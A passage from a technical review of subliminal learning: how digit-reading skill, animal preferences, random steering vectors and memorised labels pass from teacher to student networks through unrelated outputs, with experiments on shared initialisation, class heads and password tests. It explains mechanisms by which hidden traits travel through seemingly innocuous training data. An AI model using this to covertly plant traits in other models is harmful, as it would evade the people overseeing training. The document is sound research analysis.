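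By contrast, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained a similar network with 128 hidden units and six auxiliary outputs, and their students came close to the teacher's accuracy. One possible explanation is the teacher's learning rate, which was 0.0003 rather than the 0.001 Li and colleagues used. Smaller steps probably left the teacher nearer its starting weights, which makes it easier to copy.

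Harder tasks need a richer signal. Brockers and colleagues raised the number of classes using EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to the digits, while the student still copied 50 auxiliary outputs. The student's accuracy fell faster than the teacher's, which stayed high. As classes were added, the same 50 random mixtures of hidden activity had to distinguish more of them.

### Why noise works better than digits

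When Li and colleagues had the student copy the teacher's auxiliary outputs on MNIST images, it learned less than it did on noise, even though the outputs on real digits carry information about which digit is shown. It learned even less, or nothing, from digits with shuffled pixels or from a single grey image repeated.

The linear calculation from the previous section shows why this can happen. There, the student's class output on an image $x$ changed in proportion to $s \cdot x$, where $s$ was the weighted sum of the teacher's training images. For training inputs $x_u$ of any kind, the student's average first step changes that output by

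$$\eta_S\,(w_z \cdot w_h)^2\; s^\top C\, x$$

where $C$ is the average of $x_u x_u^\top$. For independent zero-mean noise, $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the earlier result comes back. For digits it isn't, because nearly all of them have ink in the middle of the image. If $\bar x$ is the average digit, the largest part of $C$ is roughly $\bar x \bar x^\top$, and this part contributes $(s \cdot \bar x)(\bar x \cdot x)$. The test digit $x$ enters only through its overlap with the average digit, which is a rough measure of how much ink it has in the middle. That is a poor way to tell a 4 from a 9.

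Li and colleagues make the same point in terms of bandwidth, saying that noise excites every direction in the network's body while digits excite only a narrow set. The repeated grey image is the extreme case because it excites only one.

The previous section's cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total movement measures how suitable a kind of noise is, and Madl calls it coverage. Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy. The noise varied in constant brightness, number of independent directions, balance of coarse and fine detail, and the shape of its distribution.

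The obvious alternative scores failed, which makes a correlation that high less likely to be misleading. The length of the student's first update, for example, had a rank correlation of −0.36 with accuracy. Noise with a strong constant brightness produces large updates that mostly miss the teacher's direction, as the formula with $C$ would suggest. Madl also predicted each condition's accuracy from a curve fitted to the others. Predictions using coverage were off by 5.6 percentage points on average, compared with 14.9 for always guessing the mean, and no rival score did better than guessing the mean.

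Madl then deliberately varied coverage by blending a poor kind of noise with a good one while keeping the overall strength of the inputs the same. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. The updates became smaller and the student made less progress in copying over the same range, so neither update size nor copying progress can explain the improvement. Even at a coverage of 0.042, the first update was more than 87 degrees from the teacher's direction.

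Coverage also predicts whether a student learns enough to count as transfer, which here means reading over 30% of the digits. Students passed this threshold in 25 of the 54 conditions. If we pick one of these 25 conditions and one of the other 29 at random, the first has higher coverage 99.7% of the time.

However, computing the score requires the teacher's weights, not just its outputs. The score's rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.45 in a small transformer that processes images in patches, and Madl does not consider it a usable screen for language models.

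### Does the student need the teacher's starting weights?

Li and colleagues call starting from the same weights as the teacher a strict prerequisite. Their student scored 9.52% when its teacher had started from different weights. Madl's students also stayed at chance with teachers that had started from different weights. The sign of the overlap predicted this in advance, because the overlap was never positive with these teachers.

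The same disagreement exists for language models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required, because two networks that begin differently won't develop the same links between a bias and the changes it causes in their outputs. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between models with different starts, which counts against this. They even saw preferences pass in both directions between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, which can't have the same starting weights because their layers differ in number and size. Claims that two models began differently need checking, however. Tang and colleagues discovered that a published set of models, supposedly made with different starting weights, had not used different random seeds for them.

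Before training the student digit network, Brockers and colleagues gave one part of it fresh random weights and left the rest with the teacher's starting weights.

| Part of the student with fresh random weights | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| None | Rises with the number of auxiliary outputs and approaches the teacher's |
| First hidden layer, second hidden layer, or both | Lower, but transfer returns with enough auxiliary outputs |
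| Auxiliary head | Much lower |
| Class head | Chance, with any number of auxiliary outputs |

So the student can learn to read digits even when its hidden layers started out very different from the teacher's. This is probably compatible with Li and colleagues' result, although the two seem to conflict. In their appendix, Li and colleagues describe the mismatched teacher only as one trained from "a different initial state", and they don't mention keeping the heads the same. The usual way to get a different start is to draw every weight again. If they did that, the student's class head was unrelated to the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues' proof then gives an average accuracy of exactly 10%, whatever happens in the hidden layers, so 9.52% is about what one would expect. Madl's mismatched teachers came from different random seeds, so the same explanation probably applies to them.

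Nobody seems to have confirmed this by repeating Li and colleagues' test with both heads shared and only the hidden layer redrawn. Their formula doesn't predict the result, because its guarantee covers only networks with the same starting weights.

The class head has to match because copying never trains it, so it must already be able to decode whatever the body is going to learn. The hidden layers are different, because copying does train them. Suppose that both networks have the auxiliary head $W_A$ and that the student, from whatever start, learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on every image:

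$$W_A\, g_S(x) = W_A\, g_T(x)$$

where $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the activities of the two networks' last hidden layers. The activities must then agree in every direction that $W_A$ reads. With $m$ random auxiliary outputs and $d$ hidden units, that is $m$ directions out of $d$, so on average a fraction $m/d$ of the teacher's signal for each digit reaches the student's class outputs. Ten outputs on 256 units pass about 4% of it, and 50 outputs about 20%. In all the other directions, the student's activity is left over from its own random start and adds noise to its answers. With a shared start, those leftovers at least begin the same as the teacher's, which helps explain why a few outputs go so much further there.

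Once there are at least as many outputs as hidden units, nothing is left over. Brockers and colleagues tested this with 500 auxiliary outputs and a million noise inputs per epoch. They froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head, and they drew the student's hidden layers afresh. The students averaged 96.82% and the teachers 96.86%, a difference well within the uncertainty. (Their appendix says that good performance requires a shared start as well as matching auxiliary heads. This student did without the shared start.)

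This experiment shows that the student doesn't need to share the teacher's initial hidden layers. But it is very different from copying three spare outputs. In general, 500 random mixtures of 256 activities determine every one of those activities, so this student was in effect copying the teacher's whole last hidden layer and then reading it with a class head identical to the teacher's. It is still surprising that a copy learned from five million images of noise also works on handwriting.

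The student can even have a different architecture from the teacher. When the two networks shared only their heads, skill still passed to students with one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher. It also passed to a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters instead of connecting every pixel to every unit. Independent random pixels don't reliably activate such filters, so Brockers and colleagues used Perlin noise, a smoothly varying random pattern from computer graphics. Average accuracy stayed below 40% even with the best pattern they tried.

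A student with new hidden layers also has to be about as flexible as its teacher. When Brockers and colleagues made the student's first hidden layer too narrow, it couldn't reproduce the teacher's outputs. With a very wide layer, it fitted the noise images in its training batches but did much worse on fresh noise, and a student that can't generalize to new noise is very unlikely to generalize to digits.

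Transfer is still unlikely between digit networks that two people build separately. Their heads will not match by chance, so networks with different starting weights still show no transfer in practice, as Li and colleagues found. Brockers and colleagues refute the usual explanation, that the student's hidden layers must start close to the teacher's.

### How exact does the match have to be?

Brockers and colleagues also disturbed one head at a time by adding random numbers to its weights before the student's training. For the auxiliary head, the quantity that matters is $r$, the typical size of the added numbers divided by the typical size of the original weights. In their approximation for small disturbances, the cosine between the student's and the teacher's weight changes shrinks on average to at most

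$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

of its undisturbed value. If the added numbers were as large as the weights themselves, up to 71% of the alignment would survive, though that stretches the approximation. In experiments, the first hidden layer followed this curve well, while alignment in the second fell off sooner.

If the auxiliary outputs all have the same relative error, the student will learn a distorted version of the teacher's hidden layer, however many outputs it copies.

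Training can repair some of the damage, because the student adjusts its auxiliary head as well as its hidden layers. In the experiments, the head always ended up closer to the teacher's than it started. Brockers and colleagues show that this repair depends on the student's and teacher's hidden layers starting out the same. The student's hidden activity then still resembles the teacher's, so moving its head towards the teacher's is the best way to predict the teacher's outputs. In principle, even a completely random auxiliary head could recover this way and let some skill pass. If the student's hidden layers are random too, this resemblance is missing, and the theory predicts that the student will learn a randomly rotated version of the teacher's hidden layer, which its class head can't use.

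Errors in the class head are permanent, but small ones do little harm. The drop in accuracy grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the drop to about a quarter. Accurate networks also tolerate larger errors, because the correct digit's logit is usually far enough above the others that a small change doesn't alter the prediction.

### A very wide last layer

Two networks that start with identical weights can still end up with heads that don't match. Brockers and colleagues started teachers and students from the same weights and varied the width of the last hidden layer, up to 10,000 units. As the layer widened, the teachers' accuracy rose quickly and stayed high, while the students' accuracy rose at first and then collapsed at large widths.

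In very wide networks, the teacher's class head moved away from its starting direction during digit training, and the student's auxiliary head did the same during copying. To find out which mattered more, Brockers and colleagues froze each head separately. Freezing the auxiliary head prevented much of the collapse in skill transfer, even though the teacher's class head still drifted, while freezing only the class head did not prevent it. Transfer still declined somewhat at large widths with both heads frozen, so their drift doesn't fully explain the collapse.

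The auxiliary head drifts because its gradient contains more and more noise as the layer widens. Summed over $N$ noise inputs, the part of the gradient that pulls a row of the head back towards the teacher's row grows in proportion to $N$. The part that pushes the row in random sideways directions grows in proportion to $\sqrt{dN}$. The useful part therefore outweighs the useless part by a factor proportional to

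$$\sqrt{N/d}$$

and going from 256 hidden units to 10,000 makes this about six times smaller. As the head wanders, the body learns to produce the right outputs through the wrong head.

When a layer is wide enough, even random hidden activities spread the digits out so well that the teacher's linear class head can separate them. Brockers and colleagues checked this by freezing the teacher's body at its random weights and training only the class head, and wider teachers did better. A very wide teacher can therefore have more of its skill in its class head, which the student never copies.

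Freezing the auxiliary head is a simple remedy, and it barely hurts performance in small networks. When Li and colleagues froze both heads, their student lost only about two percentage points. Brockers and colleagues expect transfer to work best when the last hidden layer has many more units than there are classes but no more than about 1,000, although the exact limit will depend on the task and the training.

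An unexplained dip also appears at the other end of the scale, where the number of hidden units equals the number of auxiliary outputs. The dip stayed there when the researchers switched to a 47-class version of EMNIST, so it is tied to the number of outputs rather than the number of classes. They suspect that their theory's assumption of nearly perpendicular rows fails at that point.

### A teacher that has moved too far

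More training improves a teacher, but beyond some point students learn less by copying it. Zhang and Chen trained teachers on 5,000 digits for three epochs, varying only the learning rate, so some teachers ended up much further from the shared starting point than others. As the distance grew, the students' accuracy first rose and then fell.

The rise occurs because a teacher that has hardly moved can't read digits well, and its auxiliary outputs are so close to the untrained student's that matching them barely changes the student. Zhang and Chen attribute the fall to the limits of the one-step theorem. When the teacher is far away, the sensitivities of the outputs change along the path, and many different weight changes produce similar outputs on noise. The student can then match the teacher through weight changes that are unrelated to reading digits.

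The same rise and fall appeared in a simulated quantum network, which uses adjustable operations on ten quantum bits instead of layers of weights, so the pattern isn't limited to one architecture.

Their explanation is plausible, but the sweep doesn't rule out another. A high learning rate could also turn the teacher's class head away from its starting direction, leaving the student with a good copy of the teacher's body but an outdated head. Repeating the sweep with the teacher's class head frozen would show how much each cause contributes to the drop. Madl's measurements suggest that ordinary training avoids this failure, since the linear prediction of the student's first update still held fairly well for teachers trained for ten epochs. But that covers only the first step, and small errors can add up over several hundred steps.

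### Copying outputs that have a job

All the experiments so far used the most convenient channel, with outputs that had no other purpose and inputs that probed the whole body. Zhang and Chen also tried a less convenient one. They trained a network on both MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with ten outputs for each. They made a teacher by continuing this training with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student was another copy of the original network, trained on real digits to match the teacher's ten digit logits. Zhang and Chen then checked whether it had begun to confuse trousers with sandals.

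In networks with only four hidden units, students picked up some of their teachers' fault, swapping the two classes 0.41 times as often as the teachers did (standard error 0.16 over five runs). Wider networks passed on less of the fault, and convolutional networks passed on almost none. The simulated quantum network passed on nearly all of it, with a ratio of 0.95.

To explain these differences, Zhang and Chen calculated how much of the teacher's movement towards swapping could, to first order, be reconstructed from its digit logits. The share was about 0.11 for the narrow network, close to zero for the convolutional ones and 0.73 for the quantum one. It was close to 1 for auxiliary outputs on noise. Even if a teacher changes a great deal, the student can therefore learn little of that change when it barely shows in the outputs the student copies.

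Zhang and Chen offer an intuitive explanation for the effect of width but don't test it. An ordinary network can use different hidden units for different tasks, and this becomes easier with more units. A change in how it handles clothing then has little effect on how it handles digits. With only four hidden units, both tasks must share them, so a change to one is likely to disturb the other.

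## Does the digit result refute the claim that only dispositions pass?

The digit result refutes the broadest form of the claim, that no network can acquire a skill by copying unrelated outputs. It doesn't refute two narrower forms, one about pretrained language models and the other about arbitrary facts, because the experiment involved neither.

The claim developed more in online discussion than in papers. In a comment on *Subliminal Learning*, the post in which Cloud and colleagues announced their results, a reader with the digit experiment in mind proposed fine-tuning a teacher to recite a made-up constant a couple of hundred digits long, training a student on the teacher's unrelated outputs, and asking the student for the constant. The reader guessed that the student would fail, reasoning that fine-tuning pushes a model in some direction and that the teacher's unrelated outputs reveal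 that direction only approximately. On this view, an approximate push could make the student do more of what it can already do, but couldn't teach it anything new. One of the researchers replied that they had no definite answer about how complex or precise a trait could be, and predicted that passwords of arbitrary length would be unlikely to pass to the student.

### Why the claim is plausible

Even a preference for owls transfers slightly imprecisely. In the same discussion, a reader who repeated the owl experiment on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, reported that the probability of the model naming "owl" as its favourite animal rose from 66% to 93%. But the student also named the owl as its *least* favourite about 1% of the time, which the original model almost never did. The researchers had noticed something similar, and mentioned that a student trained on owl numbers might start to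 like other birds too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) similarly argues that the usual test can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that has acquired only the concept of an owl.

If copying transmits only a rough version of what the teacher has, it should work better for dispositions than for facts, because a rough preference is still recognisably a preference, while a password with three wrong characters is useless. It is unclear what this implies for skills, since a student that reads 55% of digits correctly has learned something but still makes many mistakes.

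### Roger's password tests

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, tested whether a student model could learn passwords from a teacher, using Qwen-2.5 language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The teacher's prompt listed eight passwords, each a random UUID (a standard identifier of 32 hexadecimal characters). The student was the same model with an empty prompt. Roger trained it to match the teacher's output probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, then asked it questions like "what is password2?"

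The student showed no gain. Roger measured the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the right password, and it stayed around 100, about the same as for random UUIDs not used in training. A random UUID contains 122 random bits, so someone who knew the format and guessed blindly would score about $122 \ln 2 \approx 85$. The measure would also have detected partial learning, since knowing one character for certain lowers a blind guesser's score by about 2.8. Roger also used logit distillation, which gives a student much more information per word than sampled text does.

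But a model would have to learn 976 random bits to reproduce eight UUIDs, compared with fewer than seven to name a favourite among a hundred animals. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the passwords might be too long for the model to learn anything, and proposed trying ones as short as a single letter.

Roger's follow-up used short items, which are harder to score because a model may already favour "owl" over "eagle" before training. He ran each pair of items twice, swapping which one the teacher had and which served as the control, so that the model's existing preference cancelled out. Items transferred far better when the prompt began "you like" and the test question was "what do you like" than when the prompt began "password=" and the question was "what is the password". Transfer was also stronger for items more related to personality and in bigger models. Length can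 hardly explain a gap between two ways of framing short items, so this is better evidence for the claim than the original test.

Roger cautions that the Alpaca answers might be related to numbers or animals, and that he didn't run all the original checks, such as testing whether the effect disappears between different models. His results may therefore reflect ordinary distillation as much as subliminal learning.

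These caveats weaken the contrast between the two framings more than the finding that the long passwords failed. If an Alpaca answer mentions animals, a teacher that likes owls can raise the probability of "owl" there, and the student can copy that directly. A password prompt creates few such opportunities, so some of the advantage of "you like" could come from this overlap.

Another problem with using these tests against the digit result is that Roger's teachers had the passwords in their prompts, not in their weights. A model can copy a password from its prompt, but the student's prompt didn't contain one. In the digit experiment, the teacher's weights had changed, and the student's weights moved partly in the same direction. A closer comparison would fine-tune the teacher until it could produce the passwords without having them in its prompt. Cloud and colleagues used fine-tuning in this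 way to give teachers favourite animals, and the preferences still passed to the students.

The tests support the claim that whatever changes a model's personality passes more easily than a password does, at least when the teacher gets both from a prompt. They don't establish that only dispositions can pass.

### A possible mechanism: one constant vector

Blank and colleagues offer a mechanism that would explain why dispositions pass so easily. They argue that subliminal learning in language models mostly consists of learning a single steering vector. To find the teacher's vector, they compare the model's internal activity $h$ with and without the prompt that gives it a trait, and average over many unrelated requests $x$:

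$$v_T = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[\,h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,\big]$$

The student's vector is the average change that training makes to its activity under the neutral prompt. If $h'$ is its activity after training, then

$$v_S = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[\,h'(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,\big]$$

As the student trains on the teacher's numbers, its vector turns towards the teacher's. For students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher, the cosine between the two vectors stays around 0.1.

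Blank and colleagues then intervened on both vectors. Removing $v_T$ from the prompted teacher's activity while it wrote its numbers stopped students from acquiring the trait, and students did acquire it when $v_T$ was added in place of the prompt. Adding $v_S$ to a model that had never trained on the numbers also produced the trait, and undoing the student's change along $v_S$ removed more than half of the trait.

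The account also predicts which preferences will pass. Across 16 animals, students mostly picked up the preferences that a steering vector could produce in the model (rank correlation 0.75). Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those preferences passed. Steering worked for peacocks, but that preference passed only when training ran for ten epochs instead of two. So even if only dispositions can pass, some evidently don't. Cloud and colleagues likewise failed to transmit what they call wealth-seeking behaviour.

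If a steering vector fully explained the transfer, it would be natural for only dispositions to pass. Because the same vector is added whatever the question, it can make a model that already knows about owls mention them more often, but it's hard to see how it could supply 32 particular characters in order. More recent work fits this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* uses a student's weight changes to identify the trait it acquired, with the help of directions for words computed from the original model. The trait evidently lies along directions the model already used.

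Blank and colleagues don't claim that $v_S$ explains the whole effect. For Qwen, adding it doesn't fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing it doesn't fully eliminate that preference. Their method also misses changes that differ from one request to the next, because averaging over requests cancels them out. A skill would consist mostly of such changes, so finding that the average matters for owls doesn't show that nothing else was passed on.

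### Does any new information pass?

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Syla and Li (2026) recommend thinking of these experiments as eliciting or amplifying tendencies the model already had, not as transmitting entirely new information to it.

The notes base this on a simplified model of language models. Let $s$ be the system prompt, $p$ the user's request and $r$ the response. The assumption is that

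$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and $\psi(p,r)$ is a list of the same length that depends only on the request and response. About 10,000 numbers are enough to capture much of the structure. A prompt about loving owls then corresponds to a direction, $v_s = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. Number sequences written under that prompt tend to have a small positive overlap with $v_s$. Training on thousands of them adds up the overlaps and moves the student's own $\phi(\varnothing)$ in the owl direction, until it behaves as if it had the prompt.

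The notes also assume that fine-tuning hardly changes $\psi$. The idea of latent tendencies comes from this assumption, because it implies that the student only moves within a space that pretraining has already determined.

The algebra applies to facts as well as preferences, though. "The password is X" is also a system prompt, so it has a direction, and moving the student far enough along it would make the student more likely to answer X. For passwords to fail to transfer, the prompt must barely change the teacher's unrelated answers, leaving almost no signal to add up across them. That would fit Roger's finding that prompts with a bigger effect on personality transfer better.

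One of Blank and colleagues' experiments also counts against the idea that no new information passes from teacher to student. They steered some teachers with random, meaningless vectors and had them write number sequences. The students learned these vectors too. Within 1,000 training steps, the shift in their activity had a cosine above 0.5 with the teacher's vector. The students had no prior information about which random vectors were used, so that information must have come from the numbers.

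The amount is not small. In Qwen2.5-7B, such a vector has 3,584 entries. If they are independent normal random numbers, matching them to a cosine of 0.5 requires at least

$$\frac{3584}{2}\,\log_2 \frac{1}{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 744 \text{ bits}$$

or about six UUIDs' worth. But the student can't recite the vector, and learning it produces no recognisable trait. Meaningful vectors change behaviour because the rest of the model already responds to them. So the reading in the notes is reasonable for behaviour and too strong for information.

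### Three versions of the claim

People who say that only dispositions pass may mean any of these:

- No network of any kind can acquire a skill by copying unrelated outputs.
- Pretrained language models acquire only dispositions this way, whatever other networks can do.
- No network can acquire an arbitrary fact this way.

The digit result refutes the claim that only dispositions pass, because one good counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Kitkana and Arora's students started with random weights, so they had no existing ability to read digits that copying could elicit, yet all hundred ended up well above chance.

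A defender of the claim could reply that the skill was latent in the random weights. One commenter on Cloud and colleagues' post suggested something similar, based on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that a large random network contains small subnetworks that happen to suit a task. The teacher's training would find such a subnetwork, and copying the teacher's outputs would then activate the same one in the student.

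This might be a fair description of how the student learns, but it doesn't rescue the claim. If a skill counts as latent in a network that performs at chance, then every skill that a network can learn was latent in it, and no experiment could ever show a new one passing. The suggestion also struggles with a result from Brockers and colleagues. Their students matched their teachers' accuracy with freshly drawn hidden layers, so the two networks had no ready-made subnetwork in common there. (Those students copied 500 auxiliary outputs, a much richer signal than three.)

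The digit result also can't be a steering vector in disguise. Suppose that copying added a constant vector $v$ to the activity of the last hidden layer. The class outputs would become

$$W_C\,(g(x) + v) = W_C\,g(x) + W_C\,v$$

so every image would have the same ten numbers added to its class outputs. This can help a network that already tells digits apart. Hinton and colleagues' student recognised most of the 3s it had been missing once they raised a single constant. In an untrained network, it would mainly make some answers more common than others.

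This fits the finding by Blank and colleagues that a digit student stays near 10% accuracy when only its biases can change. Their test gave the steering account a fairly good chance, since a hidden-layer bias also affects when its unit switches on, which can differ between images. The failure would be less informative if a network also learns digits poorly from labels when only its biases can change, so that comparison would be useful. Still, Blank and colleagues claim their account only for language models.

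The digit result does not refute the claim about pretrained language models, because the digit student is neither pretrained nor a language model. The low-rank structure that the MIT notes rely on comes from pretraining. Syla and Li cite measurements by Golowich and colleagues, who found this structure in a range of modern language models but not in models at initialisation. Someone can accept the digit result and still hold that pretraining creates a set of tendencies and that copying only selects among them.

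The claim about facts also survives, because the digit test rewards a general rule. Memorised associations need experiments of their own.

Theory doesn't settle whether only dispositions pass. One of the researchers behind the theorem explained that if the teacher had trained on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl", the student should end up with a lower loss on that sentence, whatever outputs it copied. The same would apply to a sentence containing a password. But the theorem gives only the direction of the change, and the loss could fall slightly without the student being able to recite the password. The theorem also assumes that the student copies the teacher's exact, unfiltered outputs, while the owl students copied filtered samples of text.

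### Does the shared class head supply the skill?

The experiment fails unless the student has the same untrained class head as its teacher, so a sceptic might say that the student already has part of the answer in the head.

The head provides a common code, but it doesn't include the answers. When teachers had learned wrong names from scrambled labels, Madl's students learned those wrong names too. An untrained head can't contain both the right names and the scrambled ones, so the students must have learned which names to use from their teachers' outputs on noise.

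Specifying which of ten names goes with which of ten digits takes about 22 bits, and this mapping is the closest the digit experiment comes to transmitting an arbitrary fact. It's still not much like a password, which answers only a single question, because the teacher saw each name with thousands of different images and the name is part of a rule that also covers new ones.

The need for a shared class head therefore limits which students can learn, but what they learn is still a skill. It also restricts language models less than digit networks, because a student that starts from the same pretrained model as its teacher has the same output head. Li and colleagues point out that the student uses this one head, which scores every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, both to copy its teacher and later to answer.

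### Is digit reading too simple to count?

Another reply is that digit reading needs so few dimensions that it hardly differs from a disposition. Li and colleagues infer that it needs few dimensions because a student's accuracy levels off with only a few auxiliary outputs.

However, the number of outputs is a poor measure of the number of dimensions, because a single output can be enough to train a fairly good student. Feng and colleagues' limits on the rank of the weight changes are better evidence, and suggest that the premise is right.

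The simplicity of digit recognition doesn't save the claim that only dispositions pass, because it is still a skill and the student can do something on new images that it couldn't do before. But it does limit what we can infer from digits about harder tasks. As Brockers and colleagues added letters to the digits, students trained with 50 auxiliary outputs fell further behind their teachers.

The reply also suggests that the line between dispositions and skills may be in the wrong place. Li and colleagues ran a related test on Qwen2.5-7B, with a teacher that preferred cats. The student had to match the teacher's internal activity on only a few of 3,584 coordinates, chosen at random.

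| Coordinates the student matched | "Cat" answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 6% |
| 2 to 5 | 50–63% |
| 500 | About 88% |
| (Teacher) | 90.1% |

Without any such training, the model says "cat" about 3% of the time. The same warning about counting outputs applies here, since each coordinate gives the student a new number at every position in the text. But if a preference for cats and the ability to read digits are both simple changes to a network, their simplicity could be what allows them to pass. A list of random passwords can't be compressed, so it would also be less likely to pass on this view. This is a conjecture, and Roger's tests don't separate it from the claim about personality, because his long passwords were both complex and impersonal. His short items come closer to separating the two, and the framing still mattered for those.

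### A student with nothing to build on

The strongest reply is that the digit student starts from scratch, with no existing abilities, and is trained only to copy the teacher's outputs. This makes the result a clean counterexample to the universal claim, since the student has nothing to elicit. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about language models. A pretrained student already has many abilities, and adjusting how it uses them may be a much easier way to match the teacher than building a new one.

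Comparing the digit network with language models that acquire a favourite animal gives some reason to think that the two cases work differently. Blank and colleagues tested the same three variations on both:

| What the student may change, or how it trains | Digit network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Only a constant shift in activity | Stays near chance | Reproduces much of the preference |
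| All of its weights | Learns digits | No gain over the model's existing preference |
| Plain gradient descent instead of Adam | Learns digits | No transfer |

The two columns differ in every row, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the tasks, data and network sizes also differ. The last row is also disputed, since Blank and colleagues mention concurrent work in which plain gradient descent did transmit preferences between language models after careful tuning, though they couldn't reproduce it. In the digit network, the agreement between gradients that Kitkana and Arora measured is enough to build a skill from changes spread over many weights. The language models also show some agreement, but it is small, and Blank and colleagues found that a few parameters with unusually large gradients outweigh it unless the optimiser scales those gradients down.

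None of this shows that a pretrained student can't acquire a skill, because the teachers in the right-hand column had only a preference to pass on. Testing the claim about language models requires a teacher with an ability that the student lacks. Dubiński and colleagues have trained such teachers, and their students acquired part of the new ability, including some that a steering vector couldn't reproduce.

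## Can memorised facts leak from one small network to another?

Memorised facts can leak between small networks, at least when the student copies the teacher's class outputs. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had teachers memorise lists of random labels and trained students on part of each list. The students also got many of the remaining labels right, and in some settings all of them. But the students didn't copy auxiliary outputs on noise, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to pass random labels that way.

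### Why digits are a poor stand-in for facts

A rough copy of a rule is still useful, as with a student that reads 90% of digits correctly. But a student that reproduces each character of a 32-character password with 90% reliability gets the whole password right only about 3% of the time, since $0.9^{32} \approx 0.034$. At 55%, the average accuracy in the digit experiment, it would succeed about once in 200 million attempts.

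Passwords exaggerate how much harder facts are to copy than a rule, because a password is either entirely right or wrong. A fair test of facts gives credit for each one, so someone who knows 60 capitals out of 100 scores 60. Facts are still harder to copy under such a test. A student that has roughly learned what 7s look like can read thousands of 7s it has never seen, so a longer test doesn't require it to learn more. But a list of 10,000 random digits contains about 33,000 bits, and the teacher has to store all of them and the student has to recover them.

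A test of facts therefore needs labels with no rule behind them.

### Testing students on the missing part of a list

Behrens and Zdeborová assigned random labels to random inputs and trained a teacher network until it had memorised all the pairs. They then split the pairs into two parts. A student network trained on one part, with the teacher's output probabilities (its soft labels) as targets instead of the original labels. They tested the student on the other part, which it had never seen.

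The seen labels contain no information about the held-out ones, so a student trained on the seen labels alone can predict the held-out ones no better than chance. If a student does better, the information must have come from the teacher's soft labels.

In the simplest example, the inputs are points on a plane, each with one of three random labels, and the networks have one hidden layer of 100 units. Students trained on 60% of the points scored about 30% on the other points when they got only the labels, which is roughly chance, and about 50% when they got the soft labels. With 20 possible labels and larger networks, the figures were 6% and 66%.

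To memorise the points, the teacher divides the plane into regions, one or more for each label. A plain label shows only which region a point is in, while a soft label also shows which other regions are close by. A student that gets soft labels for enough points can reconstruct much of the teacher's layout, including the parts around the missing points.

### Solving for every weight

A linear model shows how this can happen. The teacher has two weights and a single logit, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose sign is the predicted label. Coin flips assigned the label plus to the input $(1,0)$, minus to $(0,1)$ and plus to $(1,1)$. If training settles on the weights $(2,-1)$, the logits are 2, −1 and 1, so the teacher predicts all three labels correctly.

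Suppose a student is given the logits for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with $(1,1)$ held out. Those two logits are the teacher's weights, so the student can compute $2 - 1 = 1$ and correctly answer plus. With only the signs, it could equally well learn the weights $(1,-2)$, which fit both seen labels but give the wrong answer for $(1,1)$.

The same thing works with 1,000 weights. Let the teacher memorise 1,500 random two-way labels, and let the student see its logits $z_i$ on 1,200 of the inputs. Each logit is one equation in the teacher's unknown weights $w$:

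$$w \cdot x_i = z_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 1200$$

With random inputs, any 1,000 of these equations are independent and have exactly one solution. The student can therefore solve for every weight, calculate the teacher's logits on the other 300 inputs and get all 300 labels right. It would get about 150 right if it had only the 1,200 labels.

The 300 labels still fit the definition of a fact as something that can't be worked out from other cases, because the other 1,200 labels don't reveal them. But they can be worked out from the sizes of the teacher's logits on those 1,200 inputs. The teacher's weights had to fit all 1,500 labels at once, so its logits on one input also depend on the labels of the others. If the teacher had stored each label separately, as in a lookup table, its outputs on 1,200 inputs would reveal nothing about the other 300.

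Behrens and Zdeborová give two thresholds for this kind of recovery. Let $n$ be the number of memorised labels, $d$ the number of weights, $\alpha = n/d$, and $\rho$ the share of the list that the student sees.

- **Capacity.** The teacher can memorise the whole list only if $\alpha$ is at most 2, when $d$ is large. This follows from a theorem published by Thomas Cover in 1965. The chance that some set of weights fits all the labels equals the chance of at most $d-1$ heads in $n-1$ coin flips. For 1,500 labels and 1,000 weights, that means at most 999 heads in 1,499 flips, which is practically certain. For 2,000 labels it is exactly 50%, and beyond that it soon drops to almost nothing.
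- **Identifiability.** The student needs at least as many logits as there are weights, so $\rho n \ge d$, or $\alpha \ge 1/\rho$.

In the example, $\alpha$ is 1.5 and $1/\rho$ is 1.25, so both conditions hold. Experiments with 1,600 weights came very close to these values. The teachers' capacity was about 1.96, and students that saw 80% of the list reached 99% accuracy on the rest at an $\alpha$ of about 1.26.

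Both conditions can hold only if the student sees at least half of the list. They also imply that a teacher leaks more when its memory is nearly full. If the same teacher had memorised only 500 labels and the student saw 80% of them, the student would have 400 equations for 1,000 unknowns. Many different sets of weights would fit those equations, so the student would only partly recover the teacher's weights. Its accuracy could still be better than chance, but not perfect.

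More possible labels make full recovery easier. With $c$ classes, the teacher has $c$ times as many weights, but each input also gives the student $c$ logits, so the student needs about the same number of inputs. The number of random labels the teacher can memorise grows roughly in proportion to $c/\log c$, so if the teacher has memorised nearly as many as it can, the student can recover the whole list from much less than half of it.

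### Temperature, and facts that pass without the rule

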